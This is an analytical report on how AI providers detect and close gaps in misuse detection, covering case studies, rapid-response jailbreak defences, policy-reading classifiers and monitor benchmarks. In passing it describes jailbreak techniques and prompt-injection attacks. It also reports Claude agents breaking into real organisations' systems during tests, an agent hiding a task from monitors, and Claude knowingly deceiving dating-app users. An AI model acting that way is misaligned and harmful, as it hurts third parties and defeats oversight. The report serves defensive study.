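Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on a scale from one to six. Of the eight it rated, the radio operation had the highest score, four, and the Kenyan operation had the lowest, one. Outside tips led Anthropic to both, and its own systems had apparently not exposed either.

Public reporting gave the first sign of a scheme in which North Koreans used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. Anthropic found many of their accounts from that reporting and others through private exchanges of information. About 61% of their activity was ordinary work on websites and apps, and another 10% was preparation for job interviews. A text classifier had little to flag, because the harm came from who was making the requests. Anthropic responded by improving its tools for matching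 activity on its platform with known indicators, such as addresses that other investigators have linked to an operation.

This kind of matching can work before anyone types a prompt. In October 2024, another North Korean group, which hides malware in fake job tests, created four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without using them. Anthropic presents this as a complete success, which it was in effect, although its detectors caught only half of the accounts. Anthropic doesn't confirm that the match with the reported addresses triggered the bans.

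### The first signs side by side

Anthropic used Clio to find a Russian-speaking malware developer. According to Anthropic, samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. A provider could use such uploads as a second signal by comparing them with code its model had recently produced.

| Case | First sign | Did existing detectors fire? | Known duration | Built afterwards |
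|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group | Detector alert | Yes, on two of four accounts | Banned before any prompt | Nothing stated |
| Espionage campaign | Probably a detector alert | Probably, but only eventually | Not stated | Better cyber classifiers |
| Data extortion | Investigation by staff | Not stated | At least about a month | A classifier and another detection method |
| Attacks on Vietnam | Investigation by staff | Not stated | Nine months | New detection systems |
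| Fake news in Bangladesh | Investigation by staff | Not stated | Not stated | Detections for its behaviour |
| Malware developer | Usage analysis | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated |
| Central African radio | Outside report | Not stated | Not stated | Detections for its behaviour |
| Kenyan posts | Outside report | Not stated | Not stated | Detection for its behaviour |
| North Korean job fraud | Outside report | Not stated | Not stated | Better matching of known indicators |
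| Influence for hire | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No specific detector named |
| Alibaba distillation | Not stated | Not stated | At least May to July 2026 | Limits on access to Claude's reasoning |

Where the first sign is known, it came more often from a person or an outside source than from an alert. This is also true of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, taken together. Two began with outside tips, two with "internal detections" and five with internal investigations. Anthropic also found the four cases of weapons development in that report through investigations.

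"Internal investigation" is a vague category, however, because it doesn't specify what prompted staff to investigate, which could have been an alert, a news story, a known suspect or a routine search. In one of the weapons cases, Anthropic used content that its safeguards had flagged to help identify the user, so a detector had fired at some point. In a biological case, a classifier blocked a grant application, and the investigation that followed uncovered a platform for evading Anthropic's restrictions. Some of the investigations in the table may also have started with an alert from a detector.

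Dates can be just as unclear. A French advertising company used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. That could be the date of detection or only the date the articles appeared. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so if it is the date of detection, at least 11 weeks passed before the operation was shut down. Anthropic nevertheless describes the disruption as early because the sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles, had not yet attracted a real audience.

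### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and it looks for unusual ones. It selected the cases in its first 2025 report because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends", and it also called them representative of broader patterns. In 2026, it wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable and novel it had found. Neither report gives the number of operations Anthropic chose from.

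Selective publication alone could explain why detector alerts are rarely the first sign of new misuse in the published cases. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 operations take place in a year. Suppose also that the company publishes 1% of those its detectors catch, since most are routine, and half of those it finds in other ways.

| How the company learns of the operation | Operations | Published |
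|---|---|---|
| Detector alert | 800 | 8 |
| Its own investigation | 40 | 20 |
| Outside report | 10 | 5 |
| It never does | 150 | 0 |

Detectors found 800 of the 850 known operations (94%) but only eight of the 33 published cases (24%), so a reader of the reports would badly underestimate the share that detectors find. The reader would also learn nothing about the operations that nobody found, because the company would publish the same 33 cases if there were 15,000 such operations instead of 150.

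The published cases may also have lasted longer than most. An operation that runs for nine months gives analysts many more chances to notice it, and more material for a report, than one that ends in an afternoon. Short operations may therefore be common but rarely published, so the durations in the table are weak evidence of how long misuse usually goes undetected.

Success stories are probably overrepresented too, since a company has less reason to publicise an operation it failed to stop. Anthropic does admit some failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in a related case it complied over many sessions without any intervention. It also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but was less consistent when the developer split the work into small tasks. These details mostly concern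 what Claude refused. They don't show how many alerts the separate detectors raised or whether anyone read them.

Anthropic rarely explains why it leaves such information out. It did explain that it keeps the number of groups in Clio secret so that people can't work out how to stay unnoticed. The same concern probably explains why Anthropic's 2026 report includes only a small sample of distillation techniques.

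That concern justifies withholding thresholds, prompts and signatures. It is a weaker reason to omit the date an operation began or whether any detector had fired, particularly after the company has fixed the gap in detection. Privacy, police investigations or embarrassment could also explain the omissions. A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing yearly totals: how many operations it shut down, how many it first found through alerts, through investigations and through tips, and the typical time between the first misuse and the first sign of it.

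## How is a detection gap confirmed and closed?

When a tip or an odd group of accounts raises suspicion, the provider still has to establish whether the misuse is real, how widespread it is and how to catch the next case. Suppose a bank sends a provider three fraudulent letters that a model appears to have written, and investigators match them to three stored conversations, none of which raised an alert.

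### From suspicion to a working detector

The sequence below puts together steps that providers mostly describe one at a time.

1. **Confirm the case.** A person reads the conversations in full and checks that the model really helped, that the accounts don't belong to authorised testers, and that the detector was running. A seeded test can settle the last point.
2. **Describe what is new.** Here the aim, fraud, is old. The technique is new: the users asked for each letter as a "sample for staff training". A good description also covers similar requests that are harmless, such as those from a bank that does train its staff this way.
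3. **Search stored traffic.** A retrospective search shows how large the problem is and supplies more examples. It can go back only as far as the provider's records do, which for Claude Fable 5 is normally 30 days.
4. **Build a provisional detector.** At first it can send cases to reviewers without blocking anything.
5. **Test it on harmless traffic,** especially traffic that resembles the misuse.
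6. **Deploy it,** with a threshold and a decision about what an alert triggers.
7. **Search again.** The first search relied on three cases, while the finished detector draws on many more, so it may find older cases that the first search missed. New traffic needs checking too, because the users may have changed their technique.

A mistake in the description affects every later step. If the description covers only the phrase "sample for staff training", both the search and the detector will miss someone who asked for an "example for a fraud-awareness course", and the provider will wrongly conclude that the gap was small.

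### When a search of old records misses something

Anthropic searched old traffic this way after its biological classifiers had failed to run on contractors' chats. Another search in 2026 shows how retrospective searches can also produce false negatives. It concerned Anthropic's own AI agents during tests, not misuse by customers.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two days later the company began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. When Anthropic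 published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic later said it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering files for METR, which was going to investigate independently. The error was apparently in choosing which transcripts to examine, in which case reading the 141,006 more carefully would not have helped.

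Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again works like a small seeded test, but four cases are weak evidence of how well the search works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also designed the wider search after it knew about these incidents, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

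A false story in a transcript can mislead a search, just as it can mislead Clio. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, and they would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The agent had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the incident as harmless. Anthropic's first scan was less vulnerable because it looked for network addresses, which stay the same whatever story surrounds them. In the bank example, investigators could likewise start with plain features, such as the bank's name, before asking a model to judge anything.

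### A detector from one example

A search may find only a handful of cases, far fewer than a classifier normally needs. To address this, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested training the detector on many variants of each known attack, written by a language model, in *Rapid Response*.

The researchers used six jailbreaking methods. One puts the harmful request into a cipher, another fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and a third steers the conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. The researchers gave the defences a few successful attacks by each method, then tested the defences on new attacks by the same method and on altered versions. For the cipher method, for instance, the initial attacks used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

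A model produced the variants by summarising how an attack worked and then writing similar attacks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per method. The researchers compared five ways to use the results.

| Defence | How it uses the known attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same methods, much weaker on altered versions |
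| Retrained classifier | The classifier that checks prompts trains on the attacks and variants | Best on both |
| Simple classifier | It learns from a numerical summary of each prompt | Also lost much of its accuracy on altered versions |
| Examples on hand | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks beside each prompt | Held up better on altered versions |
| Added text | The system appends wording meant to neutralise the attack | Sometimes better on altered versions than on the originals |

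After one example of each method, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks by an average of 99.6% for the same methods and 93.6% for altered ones, across three models it protected. When it was retrained without the variants, about 12% of all test attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set.

The study assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer soon after sending it, which is the hardest part of the problem. Its test for false positives was also fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied harmless training examples, and a filter had removed inappropriate prompts. Most of the remaining prompts look unlike a security researcher's question about malware. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the system adapts may find ways to exploit it, and that rapid response is a poor main defence when a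 single answer can do great harm.

### Later work on rapid response

In May 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response among its safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have tried to automate more of the sequence.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds a way to detect the new attack. It flags prompts unlike its training data as possible jailbreaks and learns from them. It identified 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and needed a median of two updates to block all the attacks of a new type. LlamaGuard, a widely used detector from Meta, needed twice as many under the same procedure. Because AdaptiveGuard relies on jailbreaks often containing disguised text, it is less likely to detect a harmful request in ordinary language.

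*DARWIN* (2026) trains a detector on jailbreaks that another program keeps inventing, rather than waiting for real attacks. The detector reached an average recall of 95.0% on nine sets of tests, but recall doesn't measure how many harmless requests it blocks. The method also depends on the program inventing the jailbreaks that real people will try.

Those systems mainly deal with new techniques. For a new aim, the provider has to add a new rule. *PolicyMem* (2026) stores each rule in a separate slot, so a provider can add one without starting again. Even without examples, the system gave a strong first indication that something broke a new rule, but it was bad at identifying which one. With 50 examples per rule, it identified the right rule 93% as well as a version trained on all the rules together. The version without examples may be enough for a first response, since reviewers can work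 out which rule applies.

### Detectors that read a written policy

A provider can also give a language model a written rule to apply instead of examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models trained for this job, which take a written policy and a text to judge, then return a decision and their reasoning. OpenAI developed the approach for its own safety reasoner and reports that changing a policy there takes less time than retraining a classifier.

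This flexibility requires more computation. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. Accuracy can also be lower. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every judgement was right. The larger open model was correct 46.3% of the time and the internal safety reasoner 52.2%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. A provider might therefore begin with a policy reader and collect its alerts, with human corrections, until there are enough to train a dedicated classifier.

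Models are particularly weak at applying long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule a conversation had broken. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the same kind of rules using invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

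| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a much stricter test than misuse detection usually requires. The average conversation broke about six rules, and a detector that found five of them would fail the test but still raise an alert. The large gain from checking one rule at a time matters more in practice, although the researchers also picked out the exceptions relevant to each rule for that test. A provider that needs a quick fix should probably have the detector check a short new rule separately instead of adding a paragraph to a long policy.

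GPT-5.5 also sometimes matched a keyword and ignored its context. It could mistake a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied for the chatbot's own view. A detector that makes this error might flag a bank employee who pastes in a scam letter and asks how to recognise it.

A policy reader can also give the right answer without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that a text had broken, which made the text acceptable under the remaining rules. The small general model Qwen3-4B then changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. In the other cases it was presumably relying on what it had learned in training. Such a detector may do well on familiar harms but ignore a newly written rule, much like the model that Martin and Roger asked whether a user was French.

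A provider could run the same check before deployment by removing the new rule and seeing whether alerts on the known cases stop. Training can also reduce the problem. *SingGuard* (2026) and *AdaGuard* (2026) each pair the same material with different policies during training, so that the correct answer changes when the rule does.

### What delay costs

Suppose people send 200 harmful requests a day by a new technique. The provider takes 21 days to notice and another four to close the gap. The number that get through is

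200 × (21 + 4) = 5,000.

If the provider halves the time it takes to notice the gap, it prevents 2,100 requests, compared with 400 if it halves the time to close it, because noticing takes longer. Each day saved at either stage prevents 200 requests, or more if the technique is spreading, because a shorter delay removes the last and busiest days.

These figures are invented, but Anthropic's agent incidents followed a similar pattern, with nearly all the delay coming before the review began. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began in July and identified the three incidents the next day.

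A new detector rarely closes a gap completely, either. If it catches 80% of the requests, 40 a day still get through, or another 5,000 over 125 days.

### Haste and false positives

Providers are under pressure to close a detection gap quickly, but they also need to test the new detector for false positives. If it raises no alerts on n randomly chosen harmless conversations, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a provider needs about 3,000 harmless conversations with no alerts. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service with 100,000 daily conversations could see 100 false alerts a day.

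A detector's false positive rate can be low overall but high for a small group. Suppose security researchers account for 0.2% of harmless conversations, so a sample of 3,000 includes six of theirs. If the detector flags two of those six and nothing else, its overall false positive rate is 0.07%, but its rate for the researchers' conversations is one in three. The provider therefore needs a separate test set of conversations from the people whose legitimate work most resembles the misuse.

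Security researchers are the obvious group for cyber detectors, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers a larger safety margin than those of its other models, and says it may change them in response to feedback. The Decoder reports that an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers flagged an additional 0.38% of harmless requests, which would be 380 a day at a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests daily.

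In the same invented service, suppose a provisional detector is ready after one day, and a better one will take three more. The provisional detector catches 60% of the 200 harmful requests each day and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags during those three days, it stops 360 harmful requests and about 1,500 harmless ones.

If alerts go to reviewers instead, nobody loses access by mistake, but reading about 620 alerts a day at three minutes each takes 31 hours, or a day's work for about four people. The harmful answers still reach users, although reviewers can ban the accounts behind them. Review is probably the better choice for scam letters. Blocking first is easier to defend for help with a biological weapon, where one answer might matter a great deal, if the provider then loosens the detector as evidence comes in. Similarly, OpenAI says it often launches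 new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

### What companies tell each other

Other companies can help a developer notice a detection gap sooner. A tip from OpenAI about the Kenyan operation led to bans at Anthropic, as did addresses that Google and Silent Push had reported. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks that work across many requests, through a programme on the HackerOne platform. The programme is also meant to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

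The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum didn't state in the announcement how many cases of misuse the members had exchanged or how quickly.

What companies must report to governments depends on the type of misuse. In the United States, online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. No equally broad duty covers fraud or malware, so companies have more discretion over what they report. They may also hold back because conversations can contain personal data that privacy law protects, contracts may prevent a provider from passing on a business customer's traffic, and competition law limits what rivals can tell each other about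 their businesses.

Detection tools and written rules are easier to share because they don't have to contain anyone's conversations. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed to build common safety tools. The tools include policy templates and test data, which would let a small platform copy a rule for a new scam without seeing the original case. But someone who obtains a shared rule can use it to work out what the detector looks for.

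OpenAI told ITPro that the field lacks a clear standard for companies to report harmful behaviour by their own AI agents, and that it is developing a framework (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Even without a standard, OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic within days to search its own records, where it found break-ins it had overlooked for months. A public account of what had gone wrong was enough for Anthropic to do this without OpenAI's transcripts or detectors.

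## Which new misuse leaves no visible gap?

A provider can repair a detector only after noticing a sign of the misuse, such as a tip, an odd group of accounts or a fall in alerts. Some misuse produces no such sign for a long time. Other evidence can sometimes make up for the missing alerts, but collecting most of it means learning more about users, including harmless ones.

### Misuse that never raised an alert

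When misuse has a new aim that no detector covers, alerts don't drop, because that misuse never triggered any. Its expected alert rate in the Poisson formula is zero, which makes silence certain over any period, so even a year without alerts is uninformative. This problem affected the contractor chats because a fault kept Anthropic's biological classifiers from running on them, but it also arises when a detector works as intended.

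Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two such cases. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of peptides from animal venoms and build software that optimised toxins. Another redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme. Both presented the work mainly as a search for medicines. The biological classifier let most of it through because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were scientists working on new compounds.

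A detector may also cover a kind of misuse on one model but not on another. A third researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and estimates that the help was mostly clerical. But someone watching only the alerts on the stronger models would have learned little about the project, which continued on the weaker ones.

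A new detector's alerts start from zero, whether the misuse is new or years old. For example, Anthropic recently launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, and a rise in alerts during their first weeks would not show that such work was increasing. Only a search of past usage could show how common it was before the launch.

Account information can help where the text does not. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, so the same research in a supported country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this can find aims that no classifier covers, but most of the people it exposes are suspect only because of where they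 work. Sampling all traffic with a tool like Clio would not single anyone out, but such tools are poor at finding rare cases.

### New misuse behind old misuse

In the invented service from earlier, 100 of 100,000 daily conversations are misuse, and the detector flags 80 of them. Suppose those 100 continue while other people start a scheme that the detector can't recognise. The scheme begins with five conversations a day and doubles every week, so it reaches 320 a day after six weeks. The detector still raises about 1,079 alerts a day, and reviewers still confirm 80 of them. But there are now 420 misuse conversations a day, so recall has fallen from 80% to 19%. The number of confirmed alerts would have dropped if the existing misusers had switched technique, but it stays the same here because the new scheme comes from other people.

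A single group can mask its own misuse in the same way. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards steadily blocked many of the group's requests, which could have made them look effective even though other requests succeeded. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed.

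Legitimate work can hide misuse too. Of nine accounts that Anthropic linked to a Russian group building software for attack drones, eight contained only ordinary freelance work. In another case, a criminal used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An API key is the credential that lets a company's software call Claude, so the requests came in under a genuine customer's name.

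A reviewer could read the unflagged conversations of accounts that have also triggered alerts. But in the invented service, 999 of the 1,079 daily alerts are false. If each alert comes from a different account, about 93% of the people whose conversations the reviewer reads have done nothing wrong. Waiting for several alerts on the same account would avoid exposing most of them, but it would miss misusers who seldom trigger alerts. Stolen keys are easier to deal with because the customer knows what its own software should be sending and can check its traffic without the provider reading anything.

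### Harm divided among harmless requests

Someone can split a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary, so a detector that scores them one at a time has little to flag. Anthropic found a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers while hiding the destination from suppliers. Most of the work was price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described evading European trade controls, so anyone who read the account's requests together could see the purpose.

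Linking related requests can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a harmful project, and each of seven requests is three times as likely to come from such an account as from a harmless one. One request raises the probability of a harmful project from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the requests are independent evidence, all seven multiply the odds by 3^7, or 2,187, and raise the probability to about 69%. If the user spreads them over three accounts, with no more than three requests in each, the probability for any single account stays below 3%. In practice, linking the requests helps less than this, because an honest security tester may also need all seven.

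*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on the easier version of this problem, where all the pieces appear in one conversation. The October 2026 benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent using simulated tools, such as email, to work for a user. In the divided tasks, the user splits a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests. In the injection attacks, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and versions in which the agent refuses.

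The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, most of them general models with different prompts. Each read the transcript as it unfolded and scored how suspicious it was. The main measure was AUC, here the chance that a harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

AUC doesn't measure when a high score occurs, so Pramod and colleagues also checked the timing. They defined a harm window that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the user's goal. In one transcript the window opens at message 25 and closes at message 68, so a first flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. The table gives results for four monitors, all running on the same model, Gemma 4. For the timing columns, each monitor was limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

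| What the monitor judged | AUC, divided tasks | AUC, injections | First flag in window, divided tasks | First flag in window, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from its current message alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| The content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The agent's action, in view of the whole conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
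| Suspicious passages that a first model had extracted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

On divided tasks, the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers read 21 of these and found that many concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened. When they also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the share counted as on time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they report.

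An early flag can still lead an investigator to the right conversation, so the poor timing matters less for discovering new misuse than for blocking it. A provider that blocked at the first flag would often stop someone who had not yet done anything clearly harmful.

The 10% limit is also far too loose for a large service, since it would allow 9,990 false alerts a day on 99,900 harmless conversations. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When thresholds were chosen on separate data, the share of well-timed flags on divided tasks was about 12 percentage points lower for Gemma 4's monitors. One model wrote all the agent's messages and tool results, and other models judged where the harm in divided tasks began. Two models that labelled the same 40 transcripts chose exactly the same message in 67.5%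 of them. Pramod and colleagues add that good scores don't show whether a monitor is robust against people who try to evade it.

Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to catch misuse. Pramod and colleagues cite *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control* (2026), in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and the only monitor that caught it tracked how suspicion built up.

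A provider could do something similar for people by keeping a running risk score for each account. This would require storing less data than keeping full conversations. But without the text behind an old score, a reviewer couldn't check it and a user would have trouble contesting it. Linking several accounts would require more data, such as payment details or network addresses.

Monitors can also flag users whose requests the model has already refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives and warn that a monitor is a form of surveillance. A misuse investigator might not call them false positives, since a series of refused requests can show that someone is testing the safeguards.

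### When detectors miss the same thing

A second detector helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 20 of 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, about four cases escape both. If they learned from similar examples, they could miss the same 20. The provider would then see the detectors agree on every case and could easily mistake this for accuracy.

Detectors that share a list of harms can all miss the same misuse. According to Pramod and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, the two ready-made detectors in the benchmark, have no category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction. A provider could run both and still have no detector meant for that failure.

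General models don't rely on a fixed list, but they can still fail together if they are prompted with the same kind of question. Three monitors that judged the content of the conversation had AUCs of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.59 on injections. They still raised many alerts, and the one in the table flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest setting. The likely reason is that the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions and differed only in that the agent had ignored them. Asking the same model to judge what the agent did raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.99. Changing the question can therefore help more than adding another detector of the same kind.

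Seeded tests are the least intrusive check for shared blind spots because they don't require anyone to read users' conversations. But they cover only the misuse that somebody has thought of. Second signals, such as victims' complaints and payment records, can reveal misuse that nobody anticipated. However, payment records identify people directly, and victims may have to hand over private messages to prove what happened.

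### The same request for good and bad ends

Sometimes a detector can't tell whether a use is harmful even if it interprets every word correctly. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. The harm came from advertising the apps as fully human and charging for messages, and neither fact was visible inside a single exchange. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A detector could search Claude's reasoning for such remarks. Investigators could also compare suspicious role-play traffic with the app's advertising, which is public, so checking it would intrude little on privacy.

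In biological research, the missing fact is often the researcher's purpose, which won't appear in any advertisement. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain. The project involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic was more concerned because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested the researchers were civilians.

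Another user had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The classifier didn't block it, because the stated aim was to show that removing a gene weakens the virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. The project's purpose is easy to misread. For example, the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the project as an attempt to help the viruses evade the immune system.

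Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its five biological cases intended harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

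Several scientists think the evidence doesn't support such a reading. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement doesn't prove that a weapons programme exists either, since the US military also pays for research on diseases that threaten its troops. The virologist Kristian Andersen called many, if not all, of the experiments basic biology, according to the Greek news site Dnews (*Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*). Researchers often test the effects of mutations already seen in nature, which can help explain how a virus spreads and how to treat it.

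Wain-Hobson objects in *Anthropic Park 2* that all five users hid their identity and tried to get around Anthropic's restrictions, which he thinks conscientious researchers would not do. Koblentz had already told Gounder that hiding could indicate a secret programme but could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers.

Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent here, because anyone in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. That is a more specific reason for suspicion because the regional block doesn't explain it, although ordinary scientific or commercial secrecy might.

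Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, institution and funding, and at other evidence about the country. Anthropic similarly argues that only trusted-user programmes can safely offer the most advanced biological help. Such a programme would replace guesses about intent with checks on identity and employer. To join, scientists would have to give up anonymity and perhaps reveal unpublished plans to a company. Independent researchers and those at little-known institutions could find it harder to qualify.

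Someone also has to decide who qualifies. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist quoted in Mint, is uneasy that companies make such judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". An outside body could set the criteria, but someone would still have to collect the information.

### Traffic that the provider cannot see

Zero-retention agreements rule out searches of past requests, although a classifier can still block a request as it arrives. Anthropic found that the chikungunya application was connected to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is not available. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention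 agreements.

The investigators could reconstruct some of this because the platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through accounts outside the zero-retention service, but a more careful operator would have left less evidence.

Keeping all traffic would close this gap, but it would end the zero retention that many customers choose to protect trade secrets or patient records. As a compromise, Anthropic plans to store the records for Claude Fable 5 on customers' own systems, which might leave an investigator dependent on the customer's cooperation. That works if an employee is misusing the account, but much less well if the customer is hiding something.

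Misuse can also move to another provider. The chikungunya platform's developers built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. They later tested new versions of the software with prohibited biology requests, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Anthropic's alerts from the platform could therefore fall while the research continued. Such a drop ought to suggest new misuse, but the conversations that would confirm it are in another company's records. Anthropic knew about the change because Claude had written much of the code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

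Each provider may also see only a harmless-looking part of an operation. On the dating apps, Claude wrote the conversations, another company's small model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model produced the profile pictures. Anthropic passed details to the other companies involved. Sharing network addresses or payment patterns reveals less than sharing conversations, but it can still spread suspicion of an innocent customer to other companies.

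Some people don't know which provider handles their requests. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days while customers thought they were using Kimi. Some of the requests contained confidential material, including working passwords from major Chinese companies, so Anthropic's investigation exposed private data from people who had never chosen its service.

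When people run a model on their own hardware, there may be no provider to keep records or raise alerts. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building targeting software. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude. Specialised biology models add to the problem. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) relays a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes open-source biological tools and data as a greater concern, but notes that restricting public access could slow scientific progress.

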